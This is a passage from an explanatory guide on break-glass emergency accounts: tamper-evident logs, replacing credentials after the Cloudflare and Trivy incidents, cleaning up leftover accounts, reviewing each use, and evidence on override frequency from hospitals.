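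The device could still be used during an outage, even though it won't decrypt without a log entry. It checks the proofs itself, so it doesn't need a trustworthy log operator. The firm could run the log on a small server in the same room, with no internet connection, and publish the entries later. If Dacre decrypted a password during the outage and then destroyed the server, the device's root would no longer match any log he could produce. The firm might never learn which password he had decrypted, but it would know that someone had hidden something. The firm would need to monitor any spare device in the same way, because it would keep its own root.

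### A cloud that can break the glass once

*Break-glass Encryption* (Scafuro, 2019) describes a user who stores encrypted files with a cloud provider and loses the key. The user wants the provider to be able to help, but also wants to detect and prove any access made without permission. Sharing the key among several friends doesn't achieve this, because together they could decrypt everything without the user noticing. Any quorum of custodians could do the same.

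Someone who has lost all her secrets can't prove who she is, so the provider has to send an alert to an address she registered earlier, wait for a fixed time, and treat silence as permission. If she still has her secrets, she can use them to object. Her silence must be publicly verifiable, or the provider could pretend she never replied. Scafuro suggests posting the request on a blockchain or relying on an email company as a witness.

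The provider opens files with a hardware token that the owner prepared in advance. For each request, the token decrypts one file, encrypts the result for the requester and produces a replacement file marked as broken. The provider must sign every request, which gives the owner proof of it. The token doesn't check whether the owner gave permission, because people can settle any dispute about that later.

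A dishonest provider might discard the marked file and keep the original. To stop this, each file contains the time of its last update, and the token re-encrypts all the files at regular intervals. If the owner downloads an out-of-date file, she knows the provider has cheated. The token also records which files it broke during the latest interval, so that the provider can't have an unmarked copy refreshed. A customer with a million files and hourly updates would need about 278 re-encryptions per second.

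Scafuro proves that the scheme behaves like an ideal trusted party enforcing these rules. The proof assumes secure encryption and signatures, a token that nobody can tamper with, a shared clock and a working permission system. It doesn't cover attacks that extract secrets by measuring the token from outside. Each file can be broken at most once, and the owner finds out the next time she reads a file, unless the provider refuses to answer, in which case she has to go to court. The scheme relies on the provider's concern for its reputation to deter misuse, so it suits only providers with a reputation to protect. Scafuro calls the construction "admittedly impractical" and presents it as evidence that such a scheme is possible.

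Her permission mechanism would be dangerous in an outage. If the phone network and email are down, the owner can't receive the alert or object to it, so the owner's silence doesn't show consent. An organisation that used the mechanism for emergency accounts would need a rule that the waiting period starts only after somebody has confirmed that the alert arrived.

### Public logs for releasing keys

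Li, Li and colleagues, including Ryan, have since made his idea faster. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (2023) gives formal definitions and uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, with a way for users to detect that someone may have compromised it. With 300,000 log entries, decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds, and the system could identify a dishonest decryptor within 69 milliseconds. The paper guarantees detection with "non-negligible probability", not certainty.

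*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that uses a public log to record the rules for releasing decryption keys. Before a user's device encrypts its data, it checks that the key server's software and the rules on which programs may decrypt are in the log. The server then gives keys only to programs that the rules name. The log doesn't record each release of a key, so it would show that someone had added a rule for emergency access but not how often anyone used it. The design also doesn't prevent an attacker from submitting data from invented users or learning something from the length of the encrypted data.

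The contents of a public log determine whose misconduct it can reveal. Ryan modelled his log on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that let website owners spot security certificates issued without their knowledge. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) finds that publishing full certificates makes it possible to hold the issuer accountable. If monitors exchange only the logs' signed summaries, they can blame a dishonest log operator but not an issuer, and only if they check that the log has never lost an entry. Google's Chrome browser audits some certificates against the logs. The guarantees are strong for each connection it audits, but only some browsers take part, and they check a random portion. For emergency credentials, a log containing only counts would similarly show that somebody had opened too many without showing which ones. An organisation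 opens so few that it can publish and check every entry.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a way to record what AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks) do that would also suit emergency accounts. The service that receives an agent's action signs a receipt and places it in a public log, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it. The record therefore doesn't depend on the agent. For an emergency account, this works only if the account can't control the receiving server, since an administrator of that server might be able to take its signing key. Outsiders can still see which service signed each receipt.

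A detailed log of an emergency may contain passwords and customer data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that keeps only hashes and structural details in the tamper-evident log and stores the encrypted contents elsewhere. Each event has its own encryption key, which the system derives from a key for its time period, so an auditor can receive the keys to three events out of a thousand without being able to read the others. Anyone who obtains the period's key can read everything in that period. An organisation could limit the damage by starting a new period whenever someone breaks the seal on the emergency account's key, and another when that key is back in its bag.

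## Replacing credentials and removing leftovers after use

The haulage firm sealed its key in a new bag at 03:25 and considered the incident finished. Nobody checked for what the session had left behind, so the administrator account svc-backup2 remained for a week. Closing out the use of an emergency account means removing such leftovers and deciding whether the credential is still safe to keep. Official advice on that decision appears to conflict.

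### Expiry and replacement

Microsoft's main guide for Entra says an emergency credential must not expire, and GCSB recommends non-expiring passwords to prevent lock-outs. But Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a page of deployment advice, tells organisations to rotate the credentials every 90 days or immediately after personnel changes. *ISM-1590*, an unofficial copy of an Australian government control in its September 2024 wording, lists several reasons to change any account's credentials, including a suspected compromise, a change in who shares the account, and twelve months without a change.

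The advice is consistent if expiry and replacement are different things. An expiring credential stops working on a set date, whether or not anyone has prepared a new one. Suppose a password expires after 90 days and the person who should change it is a week late. If the directory server fails on day 93, the administrator will find that the password in the safe no longer works. With replacement, people choose when to change the credential, and they can normally keep the old one working until they have tested the new one. The deployment page fits this reading, because it warns that an organisation may discover in a crisis that its credentials have expired. GCSB asks for non-expiring passwords and, in the same list, for a test after credentials change, so it expects somebody to change them.

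The reminder to replace a credential should be in a person's calendar, not in the account's settings. An organisation that opens the safe for a drill every 90 days and replaces the password afterwards already meets the 90-day figure. Calendar reminders still matter for passwords that drills don't touch, such as those for old network switches, because an unnoticed copy works until the password is next changed. Reminders matter much less for a hardware key in an intact bag.

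Rules that disable inactive accounts can shut off an emergency account, just as an expiry date can. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wants organisations to disable privileged access after 45 days without use, and after 12 months unless someone revalidates it. Unlike NIST, it does not exempt accounts of last resort. A script that enforced the 45-day limit would disable an emergency account halfway between its 90-day drills, so the account needs an exemption from that limit and someone to revalidate it each year.

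### After somebody else has had access

The Australian Signals Directorate requires the custodian to change an emergency account's credentials after anyone else has had access to them, and it requires a test after every change. The custodian does the test, which avoids having to change a new password again because an engineer has tested it. A custodian from finance therefore needs enough training to sign in and carry out one harmless administrative task.

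The manual also suggests password managers that change credentials automatically. They save work, but after the first automatic change the printed copy in the safe is out of date.

What needs replacing depends on what happened and on whether anyone could have made a copy.

| Event | Password | Hardware key |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used it in an emergency or a drill | Replace it | Register it afresh and change its PIN |
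| The bag is open or has the wrong serial number, and nobody can explain why | Replace it and investigate | Delete its registration, use a new key and investigate |
| A custodian leaves | Replace it if she could have seen it | Change the PIN if she knew it |

Re-registering a security key means deleting the old registration and having the same device generate a new key pair. This isn't strictly necessary if the custodian watched the key throughout. But in a separate guide on coping with access failures, Microsoft asks organisations to regenerate the credentials after any use of an emergency account, and doing so takes only a few minutes.

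### Credentials that a rotation missed

In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, a company that runs an identity provider for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare missed four of the thousands of credentials it needed to change, although it wrote at the time that its security team had acted quickly to identify the full scope of the compromise. The four were one service token and three service accounts, which programs use to sign in to other programs. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff had wrongly believed they were unused.

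The intruder began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the compromise. A day later, the intruder used the token and one of the service accounts to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. On 16 November the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and added it to several groups, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the service account. On 22 November the intruder installed a remote-control program on the server, and afterwards copied 76 code repositories to it. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies had left the server and assumed that they had.

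An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November. Staff disabled the service account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23, but they didn't remove the remote-control program until 11:59 the next day. The last sign of the intruder was at 10:44 that morning, more than 17 hours after both accounts had stopped working. Changing only the stolen service account's password would have closed one of these three ways in. Cloudflare later replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems. It concluded that the intruder hadn't reached customer data, and an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

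None of the four credentials belonged to an emergency account, but staff could easily make the same mistake with one. An emergency account has almost no activity, so its credential looks abandoned in a list sorted by last use. A thief can still use an idle credential, so staff should delete or replace any credential they think is unused, and an emergency credential always needs replacing.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes a similar failure involving Trivy, its free tool for finding security flaws in software. In late February 2026, attackers extracted a privileged token from the system that builds Trivy. Aqua disclosed the incident and rotated credentials on 1 March, but it missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a related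 component to malicious code. The malicious code stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran it. Aqua contained the attack about three hours after it began, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published more malicious files and some of the company's internal code. Microsoft (2026) also traces the attack to Aqua's incomplete cleanup of an earlier incident.

The project's security advisory, copied by the vulnerability database GCVE, describes a second fault. Staff took a few days to rotate the credentials and didn't revoke all the old ones at once. During that time, an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new secrets as staff issued them. The advisory presents this as a possibility, so it's unclear whether the attackers came back with a credential that staff had missed or a new one they had stolen. To guard against both, an organisation that suspects theft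 should list every credential the thief could have reached and revoke them all before issuing new ones.

### Ending the session

The clean-up starts when an ordinary administrator can sign in and do the remaining work from her own account, so that the log identifies her. She should first check that normal sign-in is stable, because access can fail again after the main repair, as it did for Cloudflare's dashboard customers in November 2025. She should then save the logs before undoing anything, as Microsoft advises.

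Next the administrator ends every session the emergency account has open. Signing in to Entra gives a browser or tool an access token, which usually lasts about an hour, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without another sign-in. Signing out of the browser may not affect a command-line tool that has its own tokens, and replacing a hardware key doesn't cancel tokens obtained with the old one, so she has to revoke the refresh tokens explicitly. An access token may still work until it expires, so she should repeat her search for leftovers an hour or two later.

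Microsoft puts revoking tokens last in its list of clean-up tasks, after restoring the normal sign-in policies, so that people who signed in while the policies were relaxed must sign in again and satisfy the restored ones. The firm should follow that order for everyone except the emergency account. It should revoke that account's tokens at once, because whoever holds its session could create new leftovers while the administrator is removing the old ones.

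### Finding what the session left behind

Comparing lists of administrators from before and after the outage would have revealed svc-backup2, but checking people's accounts is not enough. A Global Administrator can also give a program its own credential and administrator rights, add an existing employee to a powerful group, or take control of the firm's Azure subscriptions. The search has to cover all of these and every sign-in method registered on every administrator account. That includes the second emergency account, because someone using the Leeds account could register an extra key on the Rotterdam one while the Rotterdam bag stayed sealed. Microsoft also asks organisations to check that nobody has set up self-service password reset with their own details, which would let them choose a new password later.

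GCSB requires agencies to keep an inventory of privileged accounts, access rights and credentials. It warns that an agency without one may overlook "backdoor" accounts for months or years, and that someone could use them to erase activity logs. The firm can also compare its current accounts against the inventory if nobody exported a list before the emergency began.

Somebody then has to account for each difference. The administrator can delete the two dispatchers' temporary accounts once the directory server is working again, but should disable svc-backup2 rather than delete it, so that the reviewers can examine it when they judge whether it should have been created. An expiry date is useful for these temporary accounts, because an administrator can restore one by normal means if it expires too early.

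### Undoing temporary changes

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had trouble getting into its account on the social network X, and its staff asked X to switch off multi-factor sign-in. Staff regained access, but according to the SEC (2024), they didn't switch multi-factor sign-in back on until after the account was attacked on 9 January 2024. The attacker took control of the phone number linked to the account, reset the password and posted a false announcement that the agency had approved certain bitcoin funds. Multi-factor sign-in might not have stopped the attack if it had relied on text messages to the stolen number, and the agency doesn't say which method it had used. The case is still good evidence that a temporary change can last for months after the reason for it has gone.

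Entra allows larger exceptions. For organisations with an older type of multi-factor setup, Microsoft describes a last resort in which an administrator adds two address ranges, 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, to the list of trusted locations. Together they cover every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet numbering system, so Entra treats all of those addresses as trusted. Microsoft warns that Entra will then stop producing the risk warnings it bases on addresses. Leaving the two entries in place could therefore remove both the multi-factor check and the warnings that might reveal it is missing.

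Microsoft recommends recording each change, along with the previous setting, as it happens. After the outage, staff switch the regular policies back on, return the emergency ones to report-only mode and reverse the other changes. The witness could keep the record of changes. The firm should also name one person to undo each change and set a date for it, since during an outage people can easily assume that somebody else will do it.

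### Replacing, testing and resealing

Once the firm has removed the leftovers and restored the policies, it can replace the credential. If it replaced the credential first, an intruder with a leftover administrator account could register another key. The firm should normally keep the same account, because a new one would need an exclusion from the sign-in policies and an entry in the alert query.

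The firm then runs an ordinary drill with the new credential, and two people seal it as they did the first one. If anyone also opened a bag with a local administrator password or a disk recovery key during the emergency, the firm has to replace that password or key too.

The firm should also change a safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves, though Microsoft sets no deadline for this. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to remove access to systems on the day a user stops needing it, which is a sensible standard for a safe too. The firm should try the new combination several times with the door open, because a mistake discovered after the door is shut could take a locksmith hours to fix.

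### When replacement breaks the account

Some administrators would rather leave a working emergency account alone, because any change can lock them out. Somebody can register a key to the wrong account or write down the wrong PIN, and nobody will notice until the outage. Efforts to clean up can also break access. Cloudflare once released a feature to show customers when they had last used each service token, so that they could safely remove the unused ones. The feature overwrote other token data and invalidated the tokens for the affected accounts, two of which ran several of Cloudflare's own services.

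An organisation with two emergency accounts can replace their credentials one at a time. It replaces, tests and reseals the Leeds credential before starting on the Rotterdam one. Practical 365, a trade site for Microsoft administrators, recommends two independent accounts because one may become unusable. Changing both on the same evening would undermine this protection, because one person following the same faulty instructions could easily make the same mistake twice. A test between the two changes should reveal the mistake while the other account still works.

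For routine replacements, the organisation can also register the new key before deleting the old one, so that even the account it is changing always has a credential. After a suspected theft, this order would repeat the mistake in the Trivy rotation, because the thief could still sign in while staff issued new credentials. The organisation should instead disable the stolen account immediately, check that nobody has added a key to the other account, and rely on that account until the replacement has passed its test.

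## Reviewing each use afterwards

The haulage firm has disabled svc-backup2, ended the emergency account's sessions and replaced its key, but it hasn't yet decided whether Moss did anything wrong. The records show that he was typing when svc-backup2 appeared, but not why he created it, so somebody has to ask him and judge the answer.

### What the reviewers decide

Microsoft classifies each use of an emergency account as a planned drill, a response to an actual emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, or misuse. Reviewers shouldn't rely on the user's word for which it was. A drill is on the calendar, and security staff know about it in advance. A real emergency leaves failed sign-ins by several administrators and a record of the fault from someone other than the person who asked for the key.

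Microsoft defines an emergency strictly. If an engineer takes the key at night because her usual approver is slow to answer, but a colleague could have signed in normally, her use doesn't meet the definition. She may have repaired a real fault and meant no harm, yet the only outcome left for her use is the one that also covers theft. The firm should therefore record the reason as well as the outcome, so that it knows whether to speed up its approval process or call the police.

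Microsoft then has reviewers check that the logged actions match the authorised use. This matters because a session that begins in a real emergency can still include actions the emergency doesn't explain.

| Action in July | Does the failed directory server explain it? | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in at 02:31 | Yes, because normal sign-in needs that server | Find other administrators' failed attempts |
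| Two temporary dispatcher accounts at 02:44 | Yes, because dispatchers couldn't sign in | Confirm that the dispatchers needed them and that the accounts are gone |
| Administrator account svc-backup2 at 02:58 | No | Ask Moss, then check his answer |

Moss might answer that he wanted another way in if the session dropped. The firm already had one in Rotterdam, though he could have forgotten that at three in the morning. The reviewers can check his answer against facts he can't change now, such as whether he told Dacre about the account at 03:05 and whether anyone signed in with it in the following week. If he told Dacre and nobody used the account, he probably made a poor decision under pressure. A sign-in from outside the office two days later would point to something much worse.

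Reviewers should also look for expected actions that are missing from the log. If somebody borrowed the key to correct a sign-in policy but the log contains no policy changes, reviewers need to find out what the session was for.

### Peers and a central team

Barrett and colleagues write that Google mostly leaves individual teams to audit whether engineers follow good practice, but tends to centralise audits that look for break-ins. A team that keeps a service running might use its weekly meeting to review every emergency access from the previous week's on-call shift.

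Google gives this job to teammates because a reviewer has to know what an action does and, ideally, why the person needed to do it. If an engineer opens a storage server during an outage, a stranger would see ordinary repair work, but a teammate may know that the server had nothing to do with the outage. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who repeatedly uses emergency access to reach an unusual resource that they probably don't need. A single visit would prove little, but a team that meets every week can notice repeated ones. Barrett and colleagues believe this knowledge lets peers spot even very well-disguised actions, though they don't publish figures on how many peers have caught.

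Engineers also feel mild pressure to use the ordinary tools, since they know that colleagues will discuss each exception at the meeting. If the same task keeps requiring emergency access, those tools probably have a gap, and the team can build a safer command for that task.

Peers are less good at catching an outsider who compromises one team and uses its access to reach others. Each team may see only one or two odd events and have no reason to connect them with events elsewhere, whereas a central team can see them all. Google grants access to its most security-critical services so rarely that a security team checks every grant. Barrett and colleagues add that a central team may need to work with the legal and personnel departments to keep its monitoring of staff appropriate and documented.

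The haulage firm has six administrators and no central team. It uses its emergency account a few times a year, mostly for drills, so it can review every use in full. It could also send a short summary of each use to whoever monitors its network, who may recognise an address or a time from another alert.

### Reasons that a program can check

A program can do very little with a free-text explanation such as "urgent fix". Google instead uses ticket and case numbers, which Barrett and colleagues call structured justification. In their example, a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case. A program can then look up who opened the case and check that the details belong to the same customer. Barrett and colleagues say these references give the central team the context it needs to audit at Google's scale. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google requires each request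 to cite an ongoing production emergency.

The haulage firm could run four automatic checks on the incident number in the custody record:

- The incident exists.
- It was open when the key left the safe.
- Somebody other than the borrower reported it, or a monitoring system did.
- The session touched only systems that the incident affected.

The July session might well have passed all four checks, because the server failure was real and the session stayed within Entra, which the failure affected. A fifth check would have caught svc-backup2 by comparing the session with a list of the actions the firm expects for each type of incident. The list for a failed directory server wouldn't include creating an administrator.

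A valid reference proves there was an emergency, but not that the person used the account for it, and a patient insider can wait for a real outage. If the ticket system is down, the custodian can take the next number from a pre-numbered pad, and somebody can enter the incident later.

### Can a review replace approval?

Approval takes time, and during an outage there may be nobody to give it. One answer is to let administrators act alone and account for it later, as hospitals do when a clinician overrides a refusal of access. The argument for this depends on every use leaving a record, somebody competent examining the record, and misuse having consequences. Administrators who know that all three conditions hold have a reason to behave as though a colleague were watching.

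A strong step in detecting misuse can't make up for a weak one. Suppose, for illustration, that the log captures 95% of misuse, somebody reads 60% of the logs, and readers notice recorded misuse half the time. The firm then detects 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 28.5% of misuse. Perfect logging would raise the figure to only 30%, while reading every log would raise it to 47.5%. If each misuse has an independent chance of detection, somebody who misuses the account three times has a 63% chance of getting caught at least once, but reviewers may not get three chances with an account that people seldom use.

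Even if all the premises hold, the argument applies only to people who expect to face the consequences. The firm's disciplinary policy won't deter an outsider with a stolen key, and it may not do much to deter an employee with a new job abroad. Review also comes too late to undo some kinds of damage. A firm can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't take back a copied one. Google's rule for its most critical services, which drops the need for a colleague's approval only in a lockout, therefore seems right. Review is a reasonable substitute for approval when waiting would keep everybody locked out, but a poor one when a colleague is available to approve the access.

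### Whether every use leaves a record

The Firefighter feature in SAP's business software is a good test of all three premises because many organisations use it. It lets an employee who has already signed in borrow a powerful ID for a task outside their normal job. This is closer to temporary elevation than to a sealed account, but the review works the same way. According to SAP Community, the system records what the employee does and, when the session ends, notifies a reviewer, whom SAP calls the controller.

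A Firefighter log can look complete to the controller reviewing it and still omit an important change. SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC* explains that the logs include changes to database tables only if the organisation has switched on general table logging, which is off by default. SAP Community also warns that auditors will treat it as a major issue if people can sign in directly with a Firefighter ID, without going through a Firefighter session.

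A log can also record an event without enough detail to judge it. Florida Auditor General staff examined a state system, IRIS, whose logs showed who changed the database, when and how, but not the values before and after. A reviewer could see that an official had changed an amount, but not by how much. Nobody regularly compared the changes with the approvals either. The finding wasn't about emergency accounts, but the same gap in their logs would prevent a proper review.

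An insider can also get round session recording, and Google warns that software that looks for malicious commands can be evaded too. A firm can at least find accidental gaps in its logs by having a tester make a change during a drill, then asking a reviewer who doesn't know what it was to describe it from the log alone.

### Whether anybody looks

The Houston City Controller's Office examined the Firefighter IDs in the city's accounting system for its 2012 audit report, *Information Technology Department Enterprise Resource Planning (SAP) Security*. It found that staff had used these and other powerful IDs to reset passwords for their own accounts and for powerful accounts without anyone noticing.

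According to the team that ran the system, management approved each loan of an ID for a stated reason, and only the person who had asked for it received it. The software logged what people did, and staff ran and stored the logs every month, but the auditors concluded that there was no formal, documented process for reviewing them.

The SAP team replied that one employee had mistyped a password, been locked out, and used the borrowed IDs to get back in. It also said that it did review the logs. The auditors objected that this response minimised the problem, since the power of the IDs mattered as well as the number of incidents. The auditors have the better case. The team agreed that the reset had happened, but it didn't claim that its own reviews had found it. The incident may have been harmless, but it shows that approval isn't enough. An approved person used the IDs during an approved period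 for something outside the approved reason, and only somebody reading the log afterwards could have known. The team agreed to write a policy for reviewing the log after each loan. The finding doesn't include a count of unread logs.

Other public audits describe the same gap for powerful accounts in general. The Missouri State Auditor's *Statewide Accounting System Internal Controls* (2023) found that managers didn't require a supervisor to review the logged actions of the accounting system's central security administrator. The News Tribune reported that an earlier audit had already criticised the controls over security administrators. Government of Canada auditors found that one department properly reviewed who held sensitive SAP rights once a year but didn't monitor the transactions people made with them. The list of names may be easier to review because it is short and changes slowly, but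 it can't reveal misuse by somebody who is supposed to be on it.

MeriTalk, a US trade news site, summarised one set of findings in which auditors listed emergency accounts among those that staff hadn't properly authorised, recertified or revoked on time. The auditors separately reported problems with generating, reviewing and protecting audit logs.

One reason nobody reviews the logs is that there are so many. SAPinsider's *Putting Out Fires*, a trade article, describes organisations with weeks or even months of unchecked Firefighter records. It doesn't say how many organisations, and it introduces solutions to the problem, so such backlogs could be typical or exceptional. Another SAPinsider article, a promotional case study, reports that a program reviewed and closed 3,395 logs in four weeks, about 80% of the total. That implies a total of roughly 4,240 logs, which left people about 850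 to read, or more than 40 every working day.

The program automatically closed entries classed as harmless, such as transactions that only display data. That is sensible for an accounts department worried about false payments, but it would be a serious mistake where the main danger is unauthorized reading, because displaying the data is then the misuse.

### Whether anything follows

The best evidence that reviews change behaviour comes from hospital staff. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. The centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had, without permission, opened the records of patients they weren't treating. On the night of the access, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified them, that it knew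 of no work-related purpose for the access, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat incidents | 4 | 326 |
| Average incidents per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| Repeat incidents involving the same patient as before | 4 | 313 |

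The gap is very large, and the email had its effect without any disciplinary action, because the hospital punished nobody until the trial was over. Staff may still have expected punishment. The result also suggests that misuse can continue when an organisation detects it and stays silent. The 90 people who reoffended averaged more than three further incidents each, and 27% of the repeats came within ten days. However, 60% of the people who heard nothing didn't reoffend in the period.

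The trial took place in one hospital, and there are other reasons to be cautious about it. Jiang and colleagues call it nonrandomised but write that the hospital "randomly selected" the people it emailed, without explaining how. Their account of the statistics includes a sentence about Medicaid costs at non-profit and for-profit hospitals, which seems to belong to a different study. One of them worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These problems could not easily produce a difference between 2% and 40%, but they make the exact 95% reduction reported less trustworthy.

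This result is harder to apply to administrators. The trial measured whether people stopped after the hospital caught them, but the first misuse of an emergency account may do all the damage. Almost all the repeats involved a patient whose record the employee had already opened, which looks more like curiosity about one person than theft, and an email can embarrass a curious person. The hospital could also compare each access with a list of who was treating whom, while a firm has no such list of what an administrator may touch during an outage. The finding does support a modest rule that whoever reviews an emergency session should contact the account's user within a day, even if everything looks fine, so that people learn that somebody reads the log.

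Organisations can ignore findings too. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2024–25* lists 118 findings at major government bodies. About 65% concerned IT controls, which include monitoring privileged users, and auditors had first raised 78% of all 118 findings in earlier years. If nobody has to fix what a review finds, people will soon stop taking the review seriously.

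### Reviewers who want to move on

The people who understand an outage best are usually the ones who fixed it, and afterwards they want to get back to their own work. Reviewing the session closely might also embarrass a friend or reopen an incident that customers think is over. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an internal reviewer may be close to the person under review or want the organisation to succeed, while an outside auditor may want to be hired again.

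Outsiders can also miss problems for other reasons. Houston's SAP team pointed out that external auditors had examined SAP*, the most powerful ID supplied with the software, every year without raising an issue. The city's own auditors found that the ID still had rights to every transaction in the system.

The haulage firm could choose two reviewers, an administrator from Rotterdam who knows the systems but wasn't on duty that night, and somebody from personnel who has no stake in the outage. Dacre and Moss can't review themselves. Pell and Whitlock can give evidence but shouldn't be reviewers either, since their decision to release the key is also under review.

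In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, another chapter of Google's book, Adkins, Valchev and colleagues argue that senior staff should not be exempt from review, and that reviewers who lack the context to judge should be able to decline or pass the review on. They are discussing reviews of changes and access requests, but both rules suit emergency accounts, because the person who used the account is often the most senior engineer, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the commands is likely to approve them.

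They also recommend blameless postmortems, which study an outage for patterns the organisation can fix, without punishing anyone, so that people aren't afraid to report mistakes. That conflicts with the premise that misuse has consequences. If the firm examines the server failure and svc-backup2 in the same meeting, it may excuse Moss too readily or frighten Dacre into saying less about his own errors. It should hold two meetings. The first should cover why the server failed and why normal access failed with it, and nobody should face discipline for an honest answer. The second should cover only who used the account and whether they stayed within the stated need.

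Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps if the organisation's culture doesn't support them. They don't offer a way to measure this, but signs include reviews that always take five minutes and never produce a question. The firm can also test its reviewers. In one drill a year, the tester does something harmless that isn't in the plan, such as creating a disabled account with an odd name, and tells only the finance director. If the review misses this, the firm should change the reviewers or give them more time.

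## How often emergency access becomes routine

Reviewers judge each use of an emergency account separately, so they can find a reasonable excuse for every session in a year and still miss that engineers have stopped relying on normal access. Somebody also has to count the uses and look at them together.

Frequent use of an emergency account weakens the checks on it, even if nobody steals anything. The haulage firm's duty officer can ring somebody about each alert because there are only a handful a year. If administrators used the account five times a week, she would get about 260 alerts a year and would probably stop ringing, so a thief's sign-in could go unchecked. Custodians who release a key every day also have little reason to keep asking what it is for.

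### What to count

Emergency access has become routine when people keep using it for needs the organisation could have foreseen and met another way. Suppose a software company's engineers used their emergency account 30 times in a year, including four drills. Of the other 26 uses, six happened while normal sign-in was down, twelve were to restart a stuck payment queue, and five were because nobody answered a request for temporary administrator rights. For the remaining three, the custody record contains only the word "urgent". One engineer, Ostrow, made 11 of the 26 uses.

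| Measure | What to divide by | Result | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month, without drills | Months in the period | 26 ÷ 12 = 2.2 | More engineers and more systems produce more uses |
| Share that belong to a declared lock-out | All uses except drills | 6 ÷ 26 = 23% | Somebody can declare an incident to justify a use |
| Share with the most common reason | Uses with a reason specific enough to compare | 12 ÷ 23 = 52% | Vague reasons hide repetition |
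| Share by the most frequent user | All uses except drills, set against that person's share of on-call shifts | 11 ÷ 26 = 42% | The person on call most often will use the account most often |

If Ostrow worked a quarter of the on-call shifts, the company would expect six or seven uses from her, so it has reason to ask why she had 11. She may simply be the only engineer who knows how to restart the queue.

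Measuring emergency sessions as a share of all administrator sessions can make habitual emergency access look negligible. If the company's engineers opened 5,000 administrator sessions that year, the 26 emergency sessions were only 0.5% of the total. That percentage mostly reflects how much ordinary work the engineers do, and it would barely change if all 26 uses had been unnecessary.

Small yearly counts are hard to interpret. Suppose that real lock-outs are unrelated to one another and average two a year. By chance alone, about a third of years would have three or more, so a rise from two uses to three is almost no evidence that emergency access is becoming routine. Six or more would happen in only about one year in sixty. An organisation with few uses learns more from reading the reason for each one than from plotting the totals.

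### Overrides in Norwegian hospitals

The best evidence on frequency comes from hospitals, where the record system logs every override. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, describes two kinds of override. Clinicians use the ordinary override for legitimate work that the access rules did not anticipate, and they give a reason, often from a list. The emergency override usually has more safeguards. Clinicians may have to type a reason and a password, repeat the procedure for each part of the record, and finish before the access expires.

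Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system whose staff relied heavily on overrides. They concluded that the uses were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also judged that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were either standard choices or uninformative.

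Hystad gives figures from a later study by Rostad. In one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the ordinary override 54,096 times, or about 1,800 times a day, which was 17% of all record openings. They used the emergency override only 67 times. Hystad puts this at 0.07% of openings, but if 54,096 is 17% of openings, the total is about 318,000 and the share is about 0.02%.

The 17% measures how badly the access rules fitted lawful work, not how often staff misused the ordinary override, which the hospitals provided for that work. The 67 emergency uses, about eight per hospital in the month, are probably the closer comparison for an emergency account. The contrast suggests that an easier, signed-in route for ordinary exceptions can keep people from using the emergency route for them. It doesn't prove this, because the emergency override was also more trouble to use.

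Staff at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, used the ordinary override for about 15% of the documents they opened, according to a 2008 project that Hystad cites. That is close to 17%, although the 17% figure counts record openings rather than documents. About a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found the override irritating and the rest said that one gets used to it. Both answers are bad signs, because the override depends on people stopping to think.

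Auditing fails because there are too many overrides to review. Staff at Rikshospitalet looked up records over a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those look-ups involved an override, reviewers would have about 150,000 to check. At two minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for a month.

Software can reduce the number of accesses that people have to review. In a pilot that ended in 2012, a program scored about 7.3 million look-ups at Oslo hospitals for unusual patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29 of them. That is a manageable number to review, but it doesn't show how much misuse received a low score. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on simulated logs. In one set-up, even the most precise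 method was wrong about roughly a third of the accesses it flagged. Another set-up reached a precision of 99.8%, but simulated staff may be much easier to classify than real ones. A sealed account avoids these errors only while it has few enough sessions for people to read in full.

### A warning screen in Porto

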